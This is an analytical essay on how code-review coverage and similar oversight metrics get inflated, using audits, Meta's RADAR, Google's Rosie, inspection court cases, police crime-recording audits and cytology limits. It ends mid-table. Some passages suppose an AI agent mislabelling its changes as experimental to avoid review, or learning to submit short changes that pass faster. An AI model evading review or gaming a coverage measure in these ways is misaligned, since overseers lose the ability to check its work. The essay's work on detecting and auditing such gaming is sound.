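Employers' discretion may also have affected what the published audits reported. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. US regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. Most of the tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result could also decide to keep it private, because publishing it might invite a discrimination case costing far more than the city's fines. An organisation that decides which work counts towards its total may therefore improve its apparent error rate as well as its coverage.

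Pooling data can hide problems even when an employer publishes an audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine applicants for different jobs, and even different employers, in one calculation. A tool that disadvantages women applying for one job could then look acceptable because it treats women applying for other jobs well.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Job seekers would have struggled to complain anyway,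 since they seldom know how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score.

City officials had also checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, a large enough difference to suggest that the city's checks were superficial. The city's checks also covered only companies that had posted audits, so checking those documents more carefully would not have found an employer that had wrongly declared itself out of scope. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Watching recruiters use a tool could help inspectors judge how much the recruiters depend on it, and therefore whether the employer is in scope.

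### Exempting AI-written code

Software teams have legitimate reasons for leaving some changes out of review, and Meta has exempted some changes based on risk. Suppose the 138 changes that management wants to exclude at the invented company fall into five categories. The table gives a reason for each exemption and its effect on coverage, both alone and after the exemptions in the rows above it.

| Category | Unread changes | Reason for exempting it | Coverage with this exemption alone | Coverage with this and all earlier exemptions |
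|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to outside software, submitted by bots | 40 | They arrive constantly, and other developers have already tested the code | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Files that a tool generates from reviewed source | 30 | Reading the source is quicker and catches most of the same errors | 29.4% | 38.5% |
| Experimental code | 28 | Most of it never reaches customers | 29.1% | 49.0% |
| Configuration | 25 | It changes settings and is easy to reverse | 28.6% | 64.9% |
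| Internal tools | 15 | Only employees use them | 27.0% | 80.6% |

None of these exemptions would raise coverage above 32% by itself, so each could seem harmless to the manager who approves it, but together they raise it past the company's target. The exemption for internal tools adds two percentage points if it is approved first and almost 16 if it is approved last, so it is hard to blame the final figure on any one decision.

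These reasons for exempting work don't always hold. Code that starts as an experiment may end up in the product without anyone reviewing it. A one-line configuration change can turn off a security check. An internal tool with few users may still have access to customer data or to the system that releases new software. A company could exempt most changes in each category and still require review of the dangerous ones, but it would need a reliable way to identify them.

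A company whose old policy exempts "generated code" from review could apply that exemption to everything its AI agents produce. The exemption makes sense for the tools developers have long used to turn a short specification into a long source file by fixed steps. A reviewer who has read the specification and trusts the tool has little reason to read the output. But a reviewer who reads only an AI agent's instructions cannot tell what code the agent wrote, so the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

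Reclassification is easy when the person or agent submitting a change also chooses its label. An agent could label a product change as experimental to avoid review, or mislabel it by mistake, and probably nobody would notice because nobody would read the change.

### How OpenSSF Scorecard counts code review

Few companies publish the rules behind their review figures, but one widely used counting rule is public. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs Scorecard, which scores software projects from 0 to 10 on a range of security practices and scans a million important open-source projects every week. Its Code-Review test checks whether people review changes before a project accepts them.

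The test looks at changes made over roughly the last 30 commits, according to OpenSSF documentation published by May 2024. A commit is one saved set of edits, and a single change may contain several. The documentation does not explain how the tool groups commits into changes. The grouping affects how much work the tool examines, since 30 commits could be 30 changes in one project and five in another.

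A change counts as reviewed if someone approved it on GitHub or if someone other than the committer merged it. OpenSSF calls the second case an "implicit review". This rule is generous because someone can merge a change without reading it closely. The tool also recognises approvals from two other review systems. It does not count reviews by bots or AI systems, because they give no assurance that a second person understands the code.

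Scorecard then takes points off a maximum of 10:

- 3 points if any change by a bot is unreviewed
- 7 points if one change by a person is unreviewed
- 3 more points if several changes by people are unreviewed

If all the recent changes came from bots, the result is inconclusive and the project gets no score on this test.

OpenSSF uses fixed deductions instead of a percentage to make scores more predictable, but a project with lower coverage can get a higher score. For example, two projects might each have 30 separate changes in their last 30 commits. In the first, people wrote all 30 changes and reviewed 29 of them, so coverage is 97% and the score is 3. In the second, a person wrote one change, which a colleague reviewed, and bots submitted the other 29, which nobody reviewed, so coverage is 3% and the score is 7.

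One argument for treating bots leniently is that some submit updates too often for a small team to reasonably review them all, as OpenSSF acknowledges in its FAQ. Some users wanted the tool to ignore bots completely. In mid-2024 it did not allow this because, according to the same FAQ, an attacker could take over a bot's account or disguise a malicious change as the bot's work. The three-point deduction is a compromise that keeps bots in the population but gives their unreviewed changes less weight.

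The compromise dates from a time when most bots did narrow, repetitive jobs such as updating version numbers. The documentation names two such bots and mentions "custom bots", but does not say how to treat an AI agent that writes whole features. If the tool goes by the account that submits a change, an agent would count as a person when it works through a developer's account and as a bot when it has its own bot account. A project whose only unreviewed changes were several written by an agent could then raise its score from 0 to 7 without having any more code reviewed. It would need to move the agent to a bot account and still have at least one recent change from a person.

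## When changing the counting unit is legitimate

Organisations often have good reasons to change what they count, because the work changes and old definitions stop fitting it, so a new counting rule is not in itself a sign of gaming. For example, moving an AI agent to a bot account can raise a project's Scorecard result, whether the project made the move for that reason or just to make machine-written changes easy to spot.

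Gaming a coverage figure means raising it without a matching rise in scrutiny, either by changing the counting rule or by arranging the work to suit it. Honest revision, careless review and falsified records can all lead to the same number. The invented company could get from 25% to about 80% in any of these ways:

| | What the company does | Are the records true? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest revision | Stops counting 138 changes that a tool copied from code reviewers had already read, announces this and recalculates its earlier figures | Yes |
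| Gaming | Stops counting 138 unread changes of various kinds because it needs to reach its target | Yes |
| Careless review | Has reviewers approve 160 changes in their usual 50 hours, at under 19 minutes each | Yes, but an approval now means less |
| Falsified records | Enters 110 approvals in the names of reviewers who never opened the changes | No |

The line between stretching a definition and falsifying a record depends partly on what the record is supposed to mean. If company policy says that approval confirms the reviewer has read the change, then the engineer who approved 110 changes in five minutes created 110 false records. If the policy says only that approval allows the change to be merged, the records are true and the policy is at fault. English hospitals that counted trolleys as beds stretched a definition, whereas ambulance staff who recorded a nine-minute response as eight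 minutes falsified a time.

Four tests help separate honest revision from gaming: whether scrutiny rose, whether the organisation disclosed the new rule, whether it restated its past figures, and whether it would have chosen the rule without a target to meet.

### Did scrutiny rise?

A company that reports better coverage should be able to show more reading time, a larger share of the content read or more errors caught. The invented company can show none of these when it drops 138 unread changes from the total, so its reported improvement isn't real.

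The size of the rise in reported coverage matters as well as its direction. If smaller changes let reviewers read only a little more code each week, and a company used this to justify reporting 80% coverage, most of the increase would come from gaming the measure.

A company can fail this test without acting in bad faith. If it stops counting machine-made copies, it has no reason to read anything more closely, but it can't present the resulting jump in coverage as an improvement. Total reading time can also miss a real gain, because reviewers who skip the copies and spend those hours on payment code may catch more errors without working any longer. A count of errors caught might show that gain, although it would also rise if the code got worse.

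### Disclosure and restated figures

Readers need enough detail alongside the figure to work out how a new counting rule changed it. The definitions of the UK's "legacy" asylum backlog and of cargo screening were public, but they did little to help people who heard only the headline claims. Disclosure is also more useful before anyone knows the result, as Robert Chote argued about the asylum figures.

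Restating past figures under the new rule shows how much of a rise in coverage came from the rule. Suppose the invented company, whose output has fallen to 200 changes a month, exempts some categories of work, leaving 62 changes a month that count towards coverage. Reviewers read 50 of the 62 last month and 60 of the 62 this month, and none of the exempt changes in either month.

| | Last month | This month |
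|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50/200 = 25% | 60/200 = 30% |
| New rule | 50/62 = 80.6% | 60/62 = 96.8% |

Each row shows that reviewers read a fifth more changes. If the company reports 25% for last month and 96.8% for this month, the increase of a fifth looks almost fourfold.

A company can't restate last year's coverage of AI work if it never marked which changes its agents wrote. It can still apply both the old and new counting rules from now on, as OSHA did when it changed its inspection weights. If the company has the old data and doesn't restate the figure, readers have some reason to be suspicious.

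### Would the organisation have chosen the rule anyway?

This test is the hardest to apply because it concerns something that didn't happen. Timing gives some evidence, as it did when job-training centres chose when to close cases. A written reason that predates the target helps the organisation's case, and so does using the same counting rule for internal decisions, such as how many reviewers to hire.

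It also helps to check whether the company applies an exemption consistently. If it exempts software updates because they don't need review, it should remove all of them from both the numerator and the denominator, including the ones reviewers read. A company that removes only the unread updates is probably choosing what to count to raise its coverage figure.

However, a target can prompt an honest revision. Many companies won't have considered what counts as an AI-written change until a customer asks for a coverage figure, and a definition they adopt the following week can still be sensible. Motives are often mixed. A manager who wants to stop wasting reviewers' time on trivial updates may also be pleased that excluding them raises the figure.

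Disclosure and restatement are the easiest tests for an outsider to apply, and they do the most to limit the damage. Readers can make allowances for a poor counting rule if the company passes both tests, but even a good rule may mislead them if it fails both.

### Does gaming require intent?

In ordinary speech, "gaming" a measure means manipulating it on purpose, so calling a figure "gamed" accuses somebody. On this view, a manager who adopts a bad definition in good faith has made a mistake and needs correcting, but hasn't gamed the measure. Bevan and Hood's distinction between "honest triers" and "reactive gamers" depends on motives in the same way. Requiring intent also protects useful revisions, because managers who expect an accusation whenever a figure rises may keep an outdated rule.

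The opposing view is that a misleading effect is enough to make a change illegitimate, whatever the intent. A customer who relies on an inflated 80% is equally misled whether or not the company planned it. Courty and Marschke's model classifies responses by their effect on the measure and on the real goal, without needing to establish intent. Intent is also hard to prove, since people seldom write down that they changed a definition to hit a target, and they may have persuaded themselves that they had a better reason.

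An effect-based definition also covers results that nobody planned, such as the combined effect of the invented company's five exemptions. An AI agent might learn that short changes get approved sooner and submit more of them, which could raise coverage without any person intending it.

Whether to judge by effect or intent depends on what the accusation will lead to. The effect is enough to justify correcting the figure, and a regulator shouldn't have to prove a motive before asking for a correction. But disciplining a manager for gaming should require evidence of intent.

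### Changes that Meta approves without a person

Meta has a good reason for no longer asking people to review some code changes. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that, over one year, lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% and monthly changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Together, the two increases imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review.

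Meta's response was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, which reviews and lands lower-risk changes automatically. By the time of the May 2026 paper, it had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. It treats changes differently according to where they come from:

- **Fixed transformations.** Some programs make a fully specified edit across the codebase, such as reorganising import statements. Meta reviews and approves the program once, and its changes then skip individual review even by AI.
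- **AI-generated transformations.** The output of these can vary from one change to the next, so RADAR checks every change with a risk score and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewer must place every edit in a safe category and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
- **Stored prompts for an AI agent.** Each prompt also needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, including no production incidents.
- **Changes by people.** By default, only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify. The author of a qualifying change can land it and have a person review it afterwards, or skip human review altogether if it passes stricter checks.

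RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial reporting rules and code that requires extra reviews.

Treating the first two groups differently makes sense because reading an AI agent's instructions doesn't show what code it will produce, whereas reading a fixed transformation does. Checking AI-generated changes one by one is therefore more careful than approving them as a class, but it is still not human review. The automated check also varies within Meta, where one part of the company has set the risk threshold for bots' changes so loosely that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone.

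RADAR-reviewed changes reportedly had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these changes would probably have caused fewer problems under any kind of review.

Meta's own risk model shows how large this effect can be. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then have 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average incident rate, and the other 90% have 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times. The flagged changes are therefore 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, even if reviewers treat both groups identically. RADAR usually applies a stricter cut-off and other filters, so selection could account for much, perhaps all, of the fiftyfold difference.

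Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. They add in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgment is more relevant evidence than the ratios, although it relies on hindsight and on Meta's own experts. To find out what human review adds, Meta could randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and the rest to RADAR.

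### What happens to human coverage

Removing RADAR's changes from the population would raise human coverage at Meta, but Meta publishes neither a human coverage figure nor the total number of changes needed to calculate the size of the rise. Suppose it had landed one million changes in total and people had reviewed 600,000 of them. Removing the 331,720 that RADAR landed would raise human coverage from 60% to 600,000/668,280, or 89.8%. (This assumes that no person reviewed any of the removed changes, which may be slightly wrong because some can get a human review after landing.)

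Removing such changes from the count is only one of several ways to treat them. In another week at the invented company, reviewers again read 50 of 200 changes. A fixed transformation vetted by an engineer produced 60 of the other 150, and an AI agent wrote another 40, which a second AI system checked.

| Treatment | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Count all 100 as unreviewed by people | 50/200 = 25% |
| Remove the 60 fixed edits | 50/140 = 35.7% |
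| Count the 60 fixed edits as one reviewed item | 51/141 = 36.2% |
| Remove all 100 | 50/100 = 50% |
| Count each of the 60 fixed edits as reviewed | 110/200 = 55% |
| Also count the AI system's 40 checks as reviews | 150/200 = 75% |

Counting the fixed edits as one item most closely describes the human work, because an engineer vetted one transformation once. The last row is defensible only for a figure that openly includes automated review.

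Meta does well on disclosure because it has published its eligibility rules in some detail. Its review backlog also gives it a reason for RADAR unrelated to a coverage target. Meta wants reviewers to spend the time they save on riskier changes, but the evidence on scrutiny is weaker because the paper measures how quickly changes get through review, not whether people now read the risky ones more carefully. On this evidence, exempting low-risk changes seems legitimate. It would become misleading if Meta dropped them from the denominator and announced that human coverage had risen.

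### Google's large-scale changes

Google faced a similar problem before coding agents were common. Its infrastructure teams sometimes need to make the same edit in hundreds of thousands of places, for instance to replace an old function. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that a tool called Rosie splits such an edit into pieces along project boundaries. Google then tests, reviews and submits each piece separately, and can process thousands a day.

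Google had technical reasons to split the edit into smaller changes. Its version control system can't always accept the whole edit at once, other engineers keep changing the same files, and a test failure is much easier to trace in a change to 25 files than in one to 10,000. These reasons would apply even if nobody measured review coverage, so the splitting passes the test of whether Google would have done it anyway.

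When Google sent the pieces to the engineers who owned each project, Wright found that the owners trusted the infrastructure teams too much and often gave the pieces only a cursory review. Google now sends pieces to local owners only when it needs their knowledge of the project. The rest go to one "global approver", an expert who uses software to approve every piece that matches the expected pattern and examines the exceptions by hand.

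Suppose an edit produces 5,000 pieces and the global approver examines 50 of them. Google could report 5,000 approved changes, 50 changes examined by a person, or one edit reviewed by an expert. The old system would have recorded thousands of individual human reviews, which sounds better, but scrutiny may well have increased because the global approver understands the edit and knows how it might fail.

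A committee of about a dozen people also considers the edit as a whole before the work starts. The edit's author has to explain its purpose and estimate the number of pieces. The committee usually agrees, but it has rejected edits it considered dangerous. These safeguards suit mechanical edits, most of which barely affect what the software does. They would offer much less assurance if an AI agent wrote different code for each piece, because the approver would have no fixed pattern to check against.

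### Inspecting people instead of chickens

US courts have considered whether watching someone else do a check counts as doing it. Federal law requires government inspectors to inspect "the carcass of each bird processed" for food, and has a similar rule for livestock. The law specifies a unit (a carcass) and a population (all of them) but does not define "inspection". For about 90 years, inspection meant that an inspector examined each carcass by sight, touch and smell.

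In the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) began testing a different system, in which company employees sorted good carcasses from bad ones while federal inspectors watched them and checked random samples. FSIS wanted to move staff towards risks that inspectors can't see or smell, such as salmonella. It also thought that companies had too little incentive to remove bad carcasses when the government would do it for them.

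A group of inspectors and their union sued. The government argued that every carcass would pass in front of an inspector, and that an inspector who watches an employee examine a carcass has inspected it. On that reading, coverage would have stayed at 100%. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). Judge Randolph, writing for the court, compared it to saying that umpires are pitchers because they watch others throw. He wrote that these inspectors were "inspecting people not carcasses" and that a person can observe something without examining it critically.

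FSIS then added a federal inspector at the end of each poultry line, after employees had sorted, washed and trimmed the birds. In *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman*, Randolph (2002) wrote that the question had become whether inspectors who did examine the carcasses were properly inspecting them. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, accepted the modified programme because federal inspectors would personally examine each carcass leaving the line. In *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now*, the union AFGE stressed the court's warning that it might rule differently on a permanent system.

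The second ruling settled who had to look at each bird, but people could still dispute how well the birds were inspected. In *Court Ruling on New Meat Inspection Program Is Huge Setback*, an earlier response to the modified programme by the consumer group Public Citizen, Felicia Nestor objected that inspectors could see only the birds' backs and so would miss most faecal contamination. *Food Safety* (2001), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that design flaws in the chicken trial undermined its results.

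FSIS made a version of the system a permanent option in 2014, with a general limit of 140 chickens a minute, or 0.43 seconds each. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 175, or 0.34 seconds each, which is less than a third of the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. The tasks differ because an inspector glancing at a sorted and trimmed bird can see at least part of what matters, while a doctor who sees only billing codes cannot see the patient's history.

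FSIS argues that birds sorted beforehand take less time to inspect. It also cites a study in which plants running faster than 140 birds a minute did not have significantly more salmonella. But FSIS had granted those plants waivers to run faster because they met certain criteria. The faster plants may therefore have been better run to begin with, which is the same weakness as in Meta's comparison. The Safe Food Coalition opposed the increase in line speed in its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026).

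FSIS's original plan would have done fairly well on three of the four tests. The agency announced it publicly, had a reason unrelated to any coverage figure, and could argue that its inspectors would do more good elsewhere. It had no published coverage figure to restate. The agency still lost, because the law required an inspection of each carcass and the plan offered something else. Similarly, a company that has promised customers that a person reviews every change may have good reasons to let AI systems do the reviewing while engineers monitor them, but it needs to change the promise too.

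### The person who ran the agent

It is less clear who is independent with AI-written code than it was for the courts, which could at least tell a federal inspector from a company employee. The Carnegie Mellon study by Agarwal and colleagues, published in July 2026, gives a full breakdown of who examined merged changes in 2,860 GitHub projects, with percentages averaged across projects.

| People who examined the change | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
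|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who invoked the agent counts as the author, only the last two rows count as independent review, which covers 25.4% of agent-written changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. If that person counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, the agent-written share rises to 65.5% and the human-written share stays the same. Agent-written changes go from 22.6 percentage points behind to 17.5 points ahead with no additional review.

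An organisation can reasonably either count or exclude reviews by the person who invoked the agent. That person did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes. But they decided what to ask for, so if they misunderstood the problem, they are likely to miss the same mistake in the result. They may also approve the code too readily because they want to finish the task.

The researchers report both readings, so no one gamed these figures. A company choosing between the two readings should at least be consistent. If it credits engineers with writing their agents' code when it measures productivity, but counts the same engineers as independent reviewers of that code when it measures coverage, it is probably choosing each definition for its effect on the figure.

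The choice also affects how to interpret the study's most encouraging result. By February 2026, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review had fallen from over half to roughly 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. (The 34.5% in the table is higher because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.) The rise in coverage seems to be real, because it does not depend on a change in the counting rule. But Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the apparent growth in independent review to more changes getting any review, and much less to extra people joining in.

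Other signs of scrutiny are mixed. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, which leaves more time for reading but may only reflect longer queues. Half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. The rise in the share of changes that people review also seems to conflict with the study by Yu and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both could be right, because people can review a larger share of changes while becoming more lenient in each review.

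Projects may also be choosing sensibly which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that restructured code and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as projects deciding what to review according to risk. If so, some of the remaining gaps in coverage may come from individual maintainers informally making the same judgement that Meta wrote into RADAR.

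## How to detect inflated coverage and report it better

Splitting, batch sign-off and exclusion raise coverage without giving reviewers more to read, so the coverage figure no longer matches a company's other records. The most general sign is that coverage jumps when the counting rule changes but reviewer hours don't rise to match. More specific signs are items that cluster just below a size threshold, approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the work, and exempt categories that grow faster than everything else.

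### Signs in a company's own records

The table compares the invented company's original week with three weeks in which it reaches 80% coverage. In all four weeks, its agents write 40,000 lines and reviewers read 10,000.

| | Original week | Splitting | Batch sign-off | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage | 25% | 80% | 80% | 80.6% |
| Reviewer hours | 50 | 50 | 50 (and 5 minutes) | 50 |
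| Items in the population | 200 | 750 | 200 | 62 |
| Average lines per reviewed item | 200 | 17 | 200 | 200 |
| Average time per reviewed item | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Median time per reviewed item | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | under 3 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Review time per 1,000 lines produced | 75 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |

After splitting, 50 hours of review cover 600 approved items, so the time per item falls from 60 minutes to 5. The items are also 12 times smaller, so reviewers still read 200 lines an hour and only the counting has changed. Time per item alone could not distinguish this from careless reviewing. If the company had added 550 trivial changes instead, the average would also be about five minutes, but the median would be ten seconds.

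The batch sign-off shows up in the median review time but not in the 19-minute average. The batch's 110 changes contain 22,000 lines, and reading them in five minutes would require 1,320 times the reviewers' normal speed. The approvals could have an innocent explanation, such as an engineer who read the changes during the week and approved them all on Friday. An auditor therefore needs to know when reviewers opened each change as well as when they approved it.

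The only sign of exclusion is that the population has dropped from 200 to 62 while the agents' output has stayed the same. A company can watch for this by tracking the exempt share of everything it merges, which here rises from zero to 69%. An exempt category may also grow because agents are doing more of that kind of work, so somebody should check a few exempt changes at random to see whether they belong there.

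An auditor can look for clustering by comparing the number of items just below a threshold with the number just above it. Suppose the company requires review only for changes longer than 100 lines. In one month it merges 20 changes of 91 to 110 lines, and 17 of them have 100 lines or fewer. If each change were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, 17 or more would be exempt only about 0.13% of the time. Short changes are usually a little more common than long ones, so the auditor should also check whether the same imbalance existed before the company set the threshold.

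The last row of the table is the most useful single check because none of the three methods changes it. It divides reviewer time by everything the agents produced, including work the company chose not to count. But it measures only time, so reviewers could raise it by leaving a change open on their screens without reading it. It would also rise if the agents wrote more concise code.

### Rebuilding the population from source records

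All of these checks assume that someone knows how much work there was. If the company hands over a list of 62 changes, an auditor has to rebuild the full list of changes from records that predate the decision about what to count. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary did this kind of check on the police in England and Wales. Its report *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that the 43 forces failed to record 19% of the crimes that people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year.

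When someone calls the police, the operator creates an incident record with an opening code for what the caller seems to be reporting. Staff add a closing code later, and separately decide whether to record a crime. HMIC drew its sample by opening code. If a caller reported a burglary and the police closed the incident as merely "suspicious", a sample based on closing codes would have missed it. Auditors then listened to the calls, some of them more than 45 minutes long, and used the national rules to decide how many crimes the police should have recorded. The recording rate was

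crimes recorded / crimes that the police should have recorded = 81%.

HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, the press release for the report, says that inspectors examined over 8,000 reports of crime and found that forces had failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, compared with 11% of burglaries. The fifth of crimes that went unrecorded was therefore not a random sample, and statistics based on recorded crime understated the share of crime that was violent.

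An audit of the recorded crimes alone would have missed most of this. HMIC found that the police had correctly classified 96% of the recorded crimes it checked. Errors were more common in decisions to cancel a crime record, which remove a crime from the population after it has been recorded. Of 3,246 such decisions, 664 were wrong, including more than 200 about rapes.

HMIC also checked which crimes its own sample could miss. It asked every force how crimes reached its records and compared the answers with Home Office data. About 92% of recorded crime came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, which inspectors could sample in every force. The rest came by other routes, such as an officer on patrol or a police station's front desk. A smaller check suggested that recording was worse on those routes, so the 19% figure may be an underestimate. HMIC also chose a 12-month period that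 ended before it announced the inspection, so forces had no chance to improve their recording first.

The audit measured the gap much better than it explained its causes. HMIC found little firm evidence of deliberate manipulation and mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. But in its survey of police staff, 39% of the 8,600 respondents who made recording decisions said performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. Respondents chose whether to take part, so people with a grievance may be over-represented.

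In software, the closest thing to the incident log is the version control system, which records everything a team merges. An auditor could draw changes from it at random and check whether each one is on the company's list. In the invented company, only 62 of the 200 changes are on the list, so a random sample of three has a 97% chance of including at least one that is missing. The auditor should use the label each change had when somebody first submitted it, for the same reason that HMIC used opening codes.

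Auditing is harder for AI work in two ways. HMIC did not look for incidents that the police had wrongly recorded as crimes, because earlier checks had found almost none. An auditor of review coverage would have to look for trivial changes added to raise the figure, as well as for changes left out. The merge record also may not show which changes an AI system wrote. Chan and colleagues note that many outputs will be written partly by humans and partly by AI, and that companies may need new systems to label the AI's share. Until they have such systems, it is safer to report coverage for all merged changes than for AI-written changes alone, because nobody can check which changes belong in that category.

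### Looking for fading attention in reviewers' comments

Timestamps and merge records can reveal a change in counting, but they cannot easily distinguish a reviewer who reads closely from one who scrolls at a plausible speed. Comments might help, if they become vaguer or more repetitive when reviewers stop paying attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this idea on the reviews used in *Habituation at the Gate*, and again found that approval rates rose with experience.

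The researchers took 10,104 comments that these reviewers had left on specific lines of code and calculated four measures for each:

- **Lexical diversity,** or how much the vocabulary varies.
- **Shannon entropy,** or how unpredictable the words are. For words that make up shares pᵢ of a comment, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.
- **Technical specificity,** or how often the comment mentions things like file paths, line numbers and names from the code, relative to its length.
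- **Constructive specificity,** or whether the comment asks a question, includes code or uses a word such as "rename" or "must".

None of the four measures showed a steady decline as reviewers gained experience. The share of constructive comments, for example, was 73.3% in the earliest of ten groups and 70.7% in the latest, with no trend in between. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both. Leaving out very short comments made no difference.

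Yu, Liu and Zhang then trained classifiers to look at five consecutive comments and guess whether they came from the later half of a reviewer's sequence. They scored each classifier by F₁, which combines precision (the share of "late" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of late comments it finds):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

About 55% of the examples were late, so a program that always guessed "late" would have a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F₁ of 0.71. A simple classifier using the four measures and a few related features, such as comment length, scored only 0.485.

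A different method did slightly better. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far a reviewer's recent comments had moved from their earliest ones. A small neural network using three such measurements reached an F₁ of 0.74. This was a small improvement on always guessing "late", and the network still misclassified roughly 60% of the early examples.

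The study does not show that companies could use this distance to monitor habituation, although Yu and colleagues suggest it. Here, "late" means only that a comment came later in the sequence, so the network learned to detect changes in people's comments over time. A reviewer who moves from the login page to the payment system will also write different comments, and may be reading more carefully than before. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of when a reviewer became habituated and no data on defects after merging.

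Comments also seem to be a poor early warning. The researchers found that changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in the comments' technical specificity, with little sign of the reverse. A company would do as well to watch the approval rate, which it already has. Batch sign-offs also have no comments to analyse.

### The US rule for cervical smear slides

Regulators of American medical laboratories deal with fading attention by limiting how fast people may work. Cytotechnologists check cervical smear slides for abnormal cells, and it is easy to rush because almost all the slides are normal. In the 1980s some laboratories paid them by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the present limits to a 1988 law that followed newspaper reports about these "Pap mills".

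The current regulation, in the government's online eCFR, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which averages 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories, and laboratories must record both the slides and the hours. The rule also defines the unit as one patient specimen per slide.

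New machines soon made that unit ambiguous. A semi-automated device picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and the cytotechnologist looks only at those unless something there calls for a full examination. The first such device, approved in 2003, came with a limit of 200 slides a day, and laboratories disagreed about how to count a slide that someone had examined both in part and in full. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled the matter in 2010 with *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. The times in the table come from a later FDA presentation (2016), except the last, which is the sum of the other two.

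| What the cytotechnologist examines | Count | Time it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine selected | 0.5 | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide | 1 | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 minutes |

In one of the FDA's examples, a cytotechnologist handles 100 slides in a day. Fifty need only a look at the selected areas and count as half a slide each, as do 10 small preparations. Another 20 need both examinations. The weighted total is 80, which is within the limit.

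A regulator could fix a unit for AI-assisted code review in the same way, giving partial credit to a person who checks only the passages an AI tool has flagged. But laboratories benefit from a low count, which lets them process more slides, while a company reporting coverage benefits from a high one and would therefore argue for more credit per partial check. Code changes also vary far more than slides do, so a rule would probably have to limit lines per hour. At 200 lines an hour, the engineer who approved 110 changes on Friday afternoon would have needed 110 hours.

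The smear rule has weaknesses that a rule for code would probably share. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific basis and that people may come to treat the limit as "something to shoot for". The regulation now forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. It also requires them to set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist every six months, based on accuracy, but Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists are given the maximum. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding a limit. Inspectors found the breaches by doing the arithmetic. Even so, Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons that quality has improved since 1988.

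The limit on speed comes with a direct check on accuracy. Before a laboratory reports results, a second qualified person must re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cases that the first person found normal. These must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from higher-risk patients. If the invented company copied this, a second reviewer would reread five of the 50 approved changes each week. This would take five hours and show how often the first reviewer misses something, which can't be learned from the number of approvals.

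### A fuller report

Most of what an outsider needs to judge review coverage fits in one table. Suppose the invented company reports on ten weeks of work instead of one, and merges 2,000 changes in that time. It exempts two categories from review. Reviewers read 500 changes and approve another 300 in ten batches. The company later checks changes from every level of review for defects.

| | Changes | Lines | Separate acts of approval | Reviewer hours | Changes with a defect found later |
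|---|---|---|---|---|---|
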